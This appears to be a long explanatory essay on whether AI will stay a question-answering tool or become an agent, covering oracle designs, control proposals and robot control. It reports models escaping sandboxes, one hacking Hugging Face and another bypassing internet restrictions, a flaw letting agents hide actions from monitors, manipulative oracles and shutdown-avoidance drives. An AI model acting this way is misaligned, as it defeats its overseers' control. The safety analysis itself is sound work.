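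### Whether companies could agree to stop at answers

If everyone would be safer with AI that only answers questions (an oracle), but each company gains by switching to agents, the companies need some agreement to hold back. Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, argued that this need for agreement is a reason to work on oracles rather than give up on them. He reasoned that somebody will always be tempted by a more powerful and less safe design, so people will eventually have to agree on a stopping point, whatever they build first.

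He thought oracles were a good place to stop. They could already help people invent technology and make better decisions, and could advise on building a better oracle or a safer agent. A rogue employee would probably find it harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to delete the safeguards from an existing agent. Inspectors would also have a simple rule to check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." A limit on an agent's impact would be far harder to enforce.

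Readers replied that the advantage of faster reactions would tempt companies anyway. One imagined a company that has profited from years of upgrades and is told that the next one would make its system a general intelligence. The company would insist that the system was still narrow, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes conceded that his argument is moot if no agreement of either kind is possible. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

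Byrnes recommended an agreement, and Gwern forecast what would happen without one, so their positions are compatible. But companies have since gone past the point where Byrnes wanted them to stop. When a reader asked him about a voice assistant that can phone a hospital, he counted it as an agent, and by that standard general-purpose agents are now ordinary products. A screen-only rule would have to take them away from their users. A rule that kept general-purpose AI out of robots would meet less resistance for now, because few people own such robots.

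### How acting improves the answers

Gwern's argument about intelligence applies even when nobody is in a hurry. The simplest case is choosing which data to collect. Suppose a researcher knows that a plastic starts to warp somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. If the test temperatures are picked at random, it takes on the order of 100 tests before two of them are likely to bracket the answer that closely. If the researcher picks them, they can test at 50 degrees, then at 25 or 75, and keep halving the range, which takes seven tests. Finding the answer to within a tenth of a degree takes roughly 1,000 random tests or ten chosen ones.

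More generally, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if the tests are random, and to log(1/ε) if they are chosen. Gwern cites this result from research on *active learning*, in which a system chooses the examples it would learn most from. The gain is usually smaller in messier experiments, though he cites designs that improve on an even allocation of tests by 50% or more.

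He finds similar gains throughout machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can focus on the relevant part of an image or sentence and use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. Automated search can improve on hand-made network designs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions not found in those games.

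Gwern gives the example of a robot learning to grip an object. A collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips, because a grip takes a long series of finely adjusted movements, and a system can't learn to grip from examples that don't include any. The system has to try its best guess, observe the result and try something better. Recordings of people at work contain successful grips, which partly solves the problem. But experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from them has rarely seen how to recover from one.

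The word "action" covers very different things in these examples. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph acts only inside a computer and can still give a person its conclusion as text. So most of the examples support only the narrower claim that the best advisers will make many decisions internally. The experiments and the robot arm do need something to happen in the physical world, but an adviser could ask a person to run each test, much as Karnofsky proposed that a tool could display its need for more data. That would be practical for seven tests, but not for the millions of games AlphaGo played against itself.

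### Whether an agent can always imitate a tool

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. Let T be the set of things a tool can do, which is to communicate one answer or another, and let A be the set of things an agent can do. An agent can communicate too, so A contains everything in T. If U(x) measures how good option x is for the user, then

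max U(x) over A ≥ max U(x) over T

because the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any part of it. Where acting would not help, the agent can simply answer the question.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best options available, and a real system may not find them. Gwern himself states two of the conditions, which are that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to benefit from its early experiments. For example, a robot that needs a hundred failed attempts to learn to clear a blocked filter won't help someone who has only one to clear.

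The proof also assumes that the agent pursues what the user wants. If its goal is slightly wrong, extra options give it more ways to do damage, whereas a person who reads a plan first can object. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts without asking saves its owner $2 of time per order, and a wrong order that the owner would have caught costs $100. Acting without asking is then better only if such mistakes happen in fewer than 2% of orders. If a robot saves $50 of labour on a repair but a mistake floods the flat below and costs $10,000, the limit falls to 0.5%.

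Finally, the argument requires that adding the ability to act cost nothing. This is nearly true in software, since a model that can print a command can usually run it on the same computer. But a robot's arms add to its price, even for a buyer who only asks it questions.

### Where the intelligence comes from

Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, challenges the idea that systems become intelligent by acting. He thinks a language model extends its user's intelligence the way a forklift makes its driver stronger than any weightlifter, without having plans of its own. Such a model is built mainly through *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Barak put pre-training at 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot and called the rest a light "adapter". In his view, a model can take trillions of learning steps only because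 it learns from stored data instead of having to act and wait for a reward each time.

Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, though he regards an agent as a specialised use of a general predictor. He does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, so his view does not contradict the economic argument. He and Gwern also disagree less about learning than they first seem to. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but recommends it for learning to control something complex.

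Since Barak wrote, however, developers have changed how they train models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. GPT-4.5 used ten times more again, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Companies turned instead to giving pre-trained models large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came entirely from later training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning that teaches models to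 complete tasks.

If SemiAnalysis is right, practice at tasks accounts for much more of the recent progress than the word "adapter" suggests. But all those models began as predictors, and without pre-training they would have had little ability to build on through practice. It is hard to measure how much each kind of training contributed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, and Scale AI has a commercial interest in the kind of training it says is growing. Much of the practice was also on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check an attempt in seconds.

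### When the best advice is to let the adviser act

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even an AI that only gives advice may lead its users towards making it an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be faster and more capable than anything else they could use. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the more capable the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan could also be a complicated scheme that makes the AI an agent along the way, or an arrangement in which the user consults the tool constantly and always does what it recommends.

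One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. Others complained that he was speculating about a system nobody had defined. But his argument does not depend on the machine scheming. A bookkeeper who asks a chatbot how to spend less time on invoices may get honest, sensible advice to connect the chatbot to the accounts. Another reader pointed out that ordinary process automation already tends to go from answering questions to giving recommendations to acting.

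The recommendation only makes sense if the AI has some means of acting. If someone asks about a blocked filter, a good planner would consider what is available in the flat. Usually that is only the person asking, so the planner would recommend that they clear the filter themselves. If the flat had a capable robot, the planner would recommend using it.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

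In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) largely accepts that there is pressure to automate but sees no compelling reason to build one general agent with open-ended goals. Customers want specific services, such as driving, patient care or spacecraft design, and no service needs every skill. Developers can therefore combine specialised components, test them separately and have some check the work of others. One of the services would be developing new services, so the whole collection could become as general as an AGI.

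Drexler also distinguishes decisions by urgency. In missile defence and fast trading, the slower side loses, so people will let machines act. Long-term strategy leaves more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so he expects senior people to keep the final choice. Amdahl's law supports him, since a manager who spends a day choosing a plan that takes five years to carry out adds less than 0.1% to the total time.

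Drexler's proposal does not favour AI that only answers questions. A self-driving car acts in the world even if driving is all it does. Drexler and Gwern disagree about how broad an agent's goals will be. In a home, Drexler's approach might produce a better dishwasher and a better vacuum cleaner instead of a robot housekeeper.

Language models have since weakened his case, as he accepts in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023). He had imagined specialised systems, but a single general technology can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He now thinks that general agents may be easier to build than people had believed, and that someone is likely to build them. He still knows of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than a group of task-focused ones. The agents that ran the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm had broad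 goals, and their results so far do not support giving agents such goals.

### What companies did with software agents

In 2025, AI companies openly set out to build systems that act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says this made business sense because users wanted agents and investors were excited about them. It quotes the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, who wrote in January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Google announced a method called "teach and repeat", in which a user demonstrates an online task once and the system learns to plan similar ones.

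*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the same shift for economists, who until then had mostly studied AI as a tool. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, and in May it released Codex, which carries out programming jobs with many steps. On the company's five-stage scale of progress, the third stage is agents that can work for several days on a user's behalf, and the fifth is AI that can function as a whole organisation.

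AI companies adopted the new systems quickly, at least for programming. AI now writes most of Anthropic's approved code, though a person may still choose each task and check the result. Work that AI does with only high-level supervision is closer to what Gwern predicted, but by August 2026 it made up about a quarter of the company's research and development.

A company that hands most of its programming to agents does not necessarily earn more, partly because programming is only one step in getting a product to customers. If writing code takes 20% of the total time, Amdahl's law implies that instant code makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast, because testing, approval and sales take as long as before. Competition can also limit earnings, because when every company in a market cuts its costs with the same agents, prices tend to fall and customers receive much of the benefit. A company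 might then need agents just to keep up, which is the pressure Gwern described, without earning any more. The spread of agents in programming therefore supports the prediction that companies will choose them, but it doesn't show that the agents already earn or save companies more than they cost.

### Military demand

Armed forces are a second source of pressure, and theirs applies directly to machines that move. Gwern observed that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. He adds that by 2019 the Pentagon had begun to retreat from its promise never to use fully autonomous weapons, and was discussing weapons that people could audit afterwards. *Drexler on AI risk*, a commentary on Drexler's report, considers military AI especially risky because the wish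 to get ahead of an opponent could persuade people to accept unsafe systems.

An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and the drone then has to act alone or fail. Armies therefore have a reason to want autonomy that households don't, and they can justify paying much more for it. But flying to a target requires little of the careful handling needed to replace a pump, so autonomous drones are weak evidence about repair robots.

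### Why robots may not follow software

Software agents have several advantages over robots. A developer can run thousands of copies of a programming agent at once, let each try the same problem and reset the computer after every failure. A robot arm practises in real time and wears out, and someone has to put the objects it moves back in place between attempts. A programmer can undo an agent's mistake by restoring yesterday's version of a file, but if a robot snaps a filter cap, someone has to replace it. A software agent can also be a modest addition to an existing model, while each robot has to be manufactured, maintained and sold at a price that competes with a worker's wage.

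In manual trades, demand for robots is probably stronger than demand for software agents ever was, since most of the time left to save is in handling physical objects. But demand only determines what people would pay for. People have wanted a robot housekeeper for decades, and the engineering problems are still unsolved.

Drexler describes one way for robots to partly catch up in learning. If N machines share their experience, they collect it N times as fast as one machine, and each bears 1/N of the cost of training. If the developer also corrects every new error promptly, any particular machine has at most a 1/N chance of being the one to encounter it. His example is Tesla, which by 2019 was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. People bought those cars to drive them, so Tesla could gather experience long before the cars could drive themselves. A household robot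 that can't yet do housework has no such use, so its maker has to find another way to pay for the first 100,000.

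## Proposals to keep advanced AI to answering questions

Some researchers accept that people would pay for AI that acts, but want the most capable systems to only answer questions. They doubt that anyone can specify a powerful system's goal exactly, and a mistake in the goal matters more when nobody reads the plan before the system carries it out.

A few intermediate goals also help with almost any final goal. An agent told to run a shop and an agent told to cure a disease would both do better with more money, more computers and no risk of someone switching them off. A capable enough agent might therefore pursue these things even if nobody asked it to. A system that only outputs text has fewer ways to get them.

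### Why an oracle is not automatically safe

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Its builders can confine it to isolated hardware, but this doesn't protect people from its answers, which have to reach someone to be useful. An oracle that could predict people's reactions very well might choose words that lead them to give it more freedom.

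An oracle could have a reason to influence people even if its only goal is accuracy. In an invented example, savers follow an oracle's public forecasts about a shaky bank. If the oracle forecasts that the bank will survive the month, the savers stay calm and the bank survives 95% of the time. If it forecasts failure, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. An oracle whose training rewards correct forecasts does best by forecasting failure, because the bank's fate is easier to predict in a panic than in an ordinary month.

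This problem arises only if the system can gain from the effects of its own answers. A network that learns to predict old bank records can't, because its predictions don't change the records. The risk comes when developers score a system on forecasts that people have already read.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two designs that should be safe even if the oracle is highly intelligent and does not share its users' aims. In the first, called a *counterfactual oracle*, the oracle writes an answer, and a random device hides it from everyone with a probability of perhaps 1%. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the event the oracle was asked to predict, then scores the answer against what happened. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens next.

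Let p be the probability of erasure and S(a) the accuracy score of answer a. The oracle's expected reward is

p × E[S(a) | nobody reads a] + (1 − p) × 0

The oracle's choice of answer doesn't affect p, so its best answer is the one that would be most accurate if nobody read it. In the bank example, an unread forecast can't start a panic, so the oracle forecasts that the bank will survive. Anyone who does read the forecast learns what would have happened without it.

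The design suits questions that a machine can check later. Suppose the owner of the broken washing machine asks what fault a technician would find. In the 1% of cases where the device erases the answer, a technician visits and the system compares the technician's diagnosis with the predicted one. In the other 99%, the owner gets the prediction without paying for a visit.

The oracle is much less useful for questions such as whether a new type of bridge is safe, because someone would have to build the bridge to check. It also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when its answer is withheld from the person who asked. If this happens for 1% of questions, the oracle learns from one question in a hundred, and a higher rate would leave more people without answers. The oracle also has to maximise its score on the current question alone. If it could gain from later scores, it might use the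 answers that people do read to make later questions easier.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only pick from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. For the washing machine, the answers might be to clean the filter, straighten the hose, replace the pump or call a technician. The oracle can't add an explanation, so it can't make a persuasive argument.

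The tightness of this restriction can be measured in bits of information. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so an answer from a list of eight carries at most three, while a 300-word reply can carry more than a thousand. If people have checked that every item on the list is safe to follow, even the worst choice does little harm. Developers can then do what the counterfactual design forbids and score the oracle on the results of answers that people used, such as whether the machine drained.

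An oracle that can only choose from a list can't give the right answer unless somebody has already thought of it. It could pick the most promising of eight drugs but not invent a ninth. Repeated use also weakens the restriction, because a thousand answers from a list of eight can carry up to 3,000 bits, and an oracle could coordinate its answers to send a longer message. Even a short list can include a harmful answer. If the options were "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail", the second could start a panic.

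Neither design resembles a commercial chatbot, which writes long answers and learns partly from readers' ratings of them. Someone who switched from a chatbot to either oracle would lose most of the help described in the previous sections, including the back-and-forth that lets a beginner report what went wrong.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to be more broadly useful. It would explain what it observes instead of imitating people or trying to please them. Yoshua Bengio is one of the most cited AI researchers and a winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

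It has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. A question-answering part then uses those theories to work out how probable each answer is. In symbols,

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories. The system doesn't have to pick one theory and trust it.

For the washing machine, suppose the world model starts with a 70% probability that the filter is blocked and a 30% probability that the pump is dead. The owner then reports a hum, which occurs with 80% of blocked filters and 20% of dead pumps. The probability of a blocked filter rises to 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90%. If cleaning the filter works 95% of the time when it is blocked and never when the pump is dead, the second part outputs an 86% chance that cleaning will help.

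The stated uncertainty matters most when a mistake would be serious. If the leading theory implies that an action is harmless, but a rival theory with a 10% probability implies that it is disastrous, the system should report roughly a 10% chance of disaster. A system that used only the leading theory would give no warning.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help human scientists, including AI safety researchers, and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was above a limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail also allows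 for AI that acts, and probably makes agents more attractive by making them safer to use.

It is also uncertain whether training would produce the system the design describes. Nobody can list every theory that fits a large body of data, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to get closer to the correct probabilities as computing power increases. Their safety argument depends on this, because a network that had learned to favour some outcomes could bias its probabilities by amounts too small to detect easily.

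In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, which was then a design with no working system. LawZero had about $30 million from donors and planned to start from open-source models, show that the method works on a small scale, and then seek support for larger versions.

### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes ruling out only AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at least until people have the science and institutions to control them. It would not limit all advanced AI to answering questions. A self-driving car could act alone because it only drives, and a brilliant research assistant could cover every field of science if it needed constant human oversight.

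Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", but he uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky, whose tools only displayed their results. In his sense, a tool can act and be extremely capable, provided that people's control over it keeps pace with its capability. Developers could also combine such tools into larger systems under human oversight.

Aguirre proposes to enforce the limit mainly through computing power. Companies would have to report how much they use, and governments would set hard caps on how much can be used to train a model and to run it. The cap on running a model would stop it from operating too fast for people to follow. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, he thinks governments could check compliance through those companies and build some of the limits into the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would also face strict liability,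 so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from strict liability.

All three properties come in degrees, so someone would have to decide how much of each is too much. In March 2025, Aguirre noted that autonomy lagged behind the other two. Much of the industry's work has since focused on autonomy, and the general models that companies already sell have moved towards the combination he wants to prevent.

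His rule would treat robots differently depending on how their makers build them. A robot housekeeper needs a lot of autonomy and a fairly wide range of skills, so its intelligence would have to stay well below the top human level. That may be enough for cleaning a filter. But if its maker used the most capable general model available because it was already trained, the robot would come much closer to the limit.

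### When good advice makes everyone late

A truthful oracle whose only goal is accuracy can still change the world if enough people follow its answers. In the 1960s, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a traffic problem that shows how this can go wrong.

In a standard version, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre every morning. One route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The other route starts on a similar wide road and continues on a similar narrow one. The drivers divide evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

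The city then opens a free link between the midpoints of the two routes, short enough to cross in no time. A driver can now take the first narrow road, cross the link and take the second narrow road. The first driver to try this needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. If one driver asks an oracle for the fastest route, the right answer is the route across the link.

If the oracle gives all 4,000 drivers the same advice, they all use both narrow roads and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who took a wide road instead would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody can gain by changing route alone. When the drivers ask again the next morning, the oracle will recommend the link again, and that will still be the right advice for each driver individually.

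The damage depends on how many people follow the advice. If k drivers use the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each narrow road carries 2,000 + k/2 drivers. A trip using the link then takes 40 + k/100 minutes, and a trip on an old route takes 65 + k/200.

| Drivers using the link | Trip by the link | Trip by an old route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
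| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,500 | 65 min | 77.5 min | 69.7 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | 85 min (for anyone who switched back) | 80 min |

The average trip time is lowest when 500 people use the link, but that saves only about 20 seconds. With more than 1,000 users, the average trip takes longer than before the link opened, and with more than 2,500, even the people who use it are worse off. To get the best average, the oracle would have to recommend the link to one driver in eight and send the others the slow way. It would then be deciding who gets to work early, which is closer to controlling traffic than to answering a question.

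The two designs from 2017 do not prevent the delays that result when every driver follows the same advice. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it would give each driver a travel time of 40 minutes, although the trip takes 80 once everyone follows the advice. A low-bandwidth oracle would choose from a list of three routes, but this restriction would not help because each route is safe to drive. Scientist AI could do better if someone thought to ask how long the trip would take with all 4,000 drivers receiving the same advice, since the correct answer is 80 minutes. A company whose navigation app withheld the advice could also lose customers to a rival, since drivers who use the link always arrive before those who don't.

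The traffic example shows that a person's freedom to reject each answer is a weak safeguard when every person has a good reason to accept it. It doesn't show that oracles are as dangerous as agents, because a traffic jam is a modest harm and people can respond by closing the link.

### Turning answers into commands

Another objection is that anyone can turn an oracle into an agent by writing a short program that carries out its answers. The program repeatedly prompts the oracle for the next step, carries it out and sends back the result. Controlling a robot this way also requires software that turns the answers into movement.

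Some of these designs are harder to use for controlling a robot than others. A counterfactual oracle makes a poor controller because its reward depends only on answers that nobody carries out. A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a short list of answers, but it could still drive a robot by picking from "forward, back, left, right, open, close" several times a second. The design is safe only if people check each list and read each answer, and they would not have time to do that while the robot is moving. A user could ask Scientist AI which command is most likely to get the filter out, send the answer to the robot and repeat.

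Byrnes gave the usual reply, that people need to coordinate anyway because somebody could also remove the restrictions from a carefully limited agent. The practical question is then which agreement would be easiest to verify.

Inspectors could enforce Aguirre's caps on computing power by concentrating on chip makers and large data centres. The caps would limit how capable a system is and how fast it runs, but not whether its output goes to a person or a motor. To discourage people from connecting a system to something that acts on its output, his plan relies on liability, which applies only after something has gone wrong. A ban on such connections would be easier to enforce for robots than for scripts, because a robot has to be manufactured and sold, usually under existing safety law, while a script can run unseen on a home computer.

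By late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for coordination. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on November 30 for binding federal law because voluntary measures were not enough. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of models that proved too dangerous. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These measures would limit how fast AI is developed and how intelligent it becomes, but companies could still sell agents.

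### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Twice that year, OpenAI had stopped some of its most capable models from using tools. Here, *tool use* means that a model runs code, searches the web or operates other software, and *inference* means running a model during or after its training. A model can therefore still answer in text when inference with tool use is paused.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused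 reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

A less serious incident prompted the second pause. On September 20, a model in training was trying to identify a person from clues about a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but when its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

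The model's task was to answer a question. It had tools and a reward for finding the right person, and it broke the restrictions trying to find them. The researchers who designed oracles had a similar worry, that the goal of answering correctly could lead a capable system to do much more than answer. OpenAI also said that the training reward had correctly penalised this behaviour, so the penalty was not enough to prevent it.

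The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference restarted on October 1, eleven days after the pause began. That count seems to start with the incident on September 20. OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so the wider pause probably lasted less than 11 days. The reference to internal inference suggests that the pause mainly affected OpenAI's own research, not customers' use of released models.

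OpenAI lost training time and decided not to train the model involved in the incident any further. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. The agents found some in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, so the work also helped people outside the company.

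Supervising models as they act takes continuing computing power. The best estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitored. It also said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring may still miss things. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

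When training resumed, OpenAI let the models use their tools again but kept them off the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can use browsers, operate software and run code without connecting to real websites. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation, and plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access. It built the offline world partly because many of its recent models are meant to power products such as Dots, an agent that browses the web and uses apps for customers.

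## How a general model is made to control a robot

A language model outputs text, but a motor needs a current that changes many times a second. To control a robot, a general-purpose AI can write a control program before the job starts, choose each step from a list of skills the robot already has, or generate the movements itself.

| | What goes in | What comes out | When the large model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
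| Writing a program | A task, the robot's documentation and some test data | Computer code | Before the job, and again if the code fails |
| Choosing skills | An instruction, live video and a list of skills | The next skill to use | At each step |
| Generating movements | Camera images, joint positions and an instruction | Target positions for every joint | Throughout the job |

### Writing a control program

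In Project Fetch, Claude wrote programs for a robot dog. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a harder task that Anthropic and Andon Labs have since tried, in which a drone has to fly through an office, find a particular person from a photograph and follow them. The model writes the code that flies the drone and doesn't steer it moment by moment itself. Andon Labs' *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* describes a test in which AI agents "code drones" in this way.

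The test, called Drone-Bench, divides the job into five parts, and an AI model has to write a program for each. In Reconstruct, the program turns videos of the office into a 3D model and then into a flat map of obstacles. In Localize, it matches the drone's current view to a place on that map. In Navigate, it plans a path between rooms and flies the drone along it. In Detect, it picks out the person in the drone's video, and in Follow, it keeps them in the centre of the picture at a steady distance. Andon Labs simulated all five parts so that it could repeat them quickly. To pass a part, a program must do at least as well as one that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of coding agents. The staff know AI well but are not full-time roboticists, so a better team could probably beat their programs.

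Andon Labs tested 15 models, and newer ones generally got further on every part. Claude Fable 5 did best. In ten simulated runs, it matched or beat the staff's programs at least once on four of the five parts, but its average result did so on only three. On Reconstruct, the best score was about 47% of the staff's. Fable 5 also used the grout lines on a tiled floor to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees, and it built a crude simulator to find bugs in its code before submitting it.

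On a real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than the staff's program did. But Fable 5's program could not get from room to room, because errors in the map carried over into the drone's estimate of its own position. Once, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it. Anthropic calls Reconstruct the missing piece and expects the whole job to be within reach once a model can do that part. That may be a little optimistic. If the other four parts each worked 90% of the time and failed independently, all four would work together only 66% of the time. Anthropic itself estimates that models' consistent performance trails their best single results by about six months. The test also covered only one office, at low speed and with few people.

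A program can handle only the situations its writer planned for. To remove the filter from a washing machine, a program could move a gripper to the filter cap and turn the cap anticlockwise. If the cap sticks, the program needs a rule for how much harder to turn, and another for telling a stiff cap from one that is about to snap. Both rules depend on tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, so a model has few examples to copy.

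The programs also depend on software that someone else wrote for the fastest movements. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a drone control station whose code AI wrote. AI did not write the drone's flight controller, the low-level software that commands the motors and keeps the drone level, and the paper suggests that AI may not yet be ready to write one. The drone and the robot dog both came with such software. A robot arm comes with software for moving to a given position, but not for removing a stuck cap.

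### Choosing from a list of skills

Developers can avoid writing rules for each movement by training a robot in separate skills, such as opening a flap or picking up a cup, and having a language model decide which to use next. An influential early version was SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). A language model alone makes a poor planner because it may choose a sensible step that the robot can't carry out from where it is. SayCan therefore multiplied two probabilities:

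score(skill) = P(skill helps | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current scene)

The language model supplied the first probability, and a network trained on the robot's own attempts supplied the second. Suppose the owner asks the robot to clean the filter while the flap is still closed. The language model might give "turn the cap" 0.6 and "open the flap" 0.3. But the robot has only a 5% chance of turning a cap it can't reach, and a 90% chance of opening the flap. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot opens the flap. It then calculates the scores again for the next step.

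Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried it out successfully for 74%. So more failures came from bad plans than from bad movements. But the skills were mostly simple, such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it down.

Current planners receive much more information about the scene. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that takes in continuous video and sound and can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. A developer gives it a list of tools, which may include walking to a place, searching the web or running a separate model that moves the arms. In a demonstration with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, the model used the robot's existing software to fetch a snack. Google also tested the planner with a person operating the robot remotely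 in place of the movement model. The planner then works much like the AI managers in Andon Labs' shops.

Such a planner has to recognise when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu report a test in which the model judged from video whether a task was 0–20% complete, 20–40% complete and so on. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, though some of the errors may have been only one band out. The model did better at identifying when something important happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error matters little when a robot puts a book on a shelf, but a robot pouring coffee at 50 millilitres a second will spill some if it stops a second late.

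Planning also can't supply a missing skill. If nobody has trained the robot to free a stuck cap, a planner can detect the problem and request help, but it can't get the cap off. Small failures add up over a long job unless the planner detects them and retries those steps.

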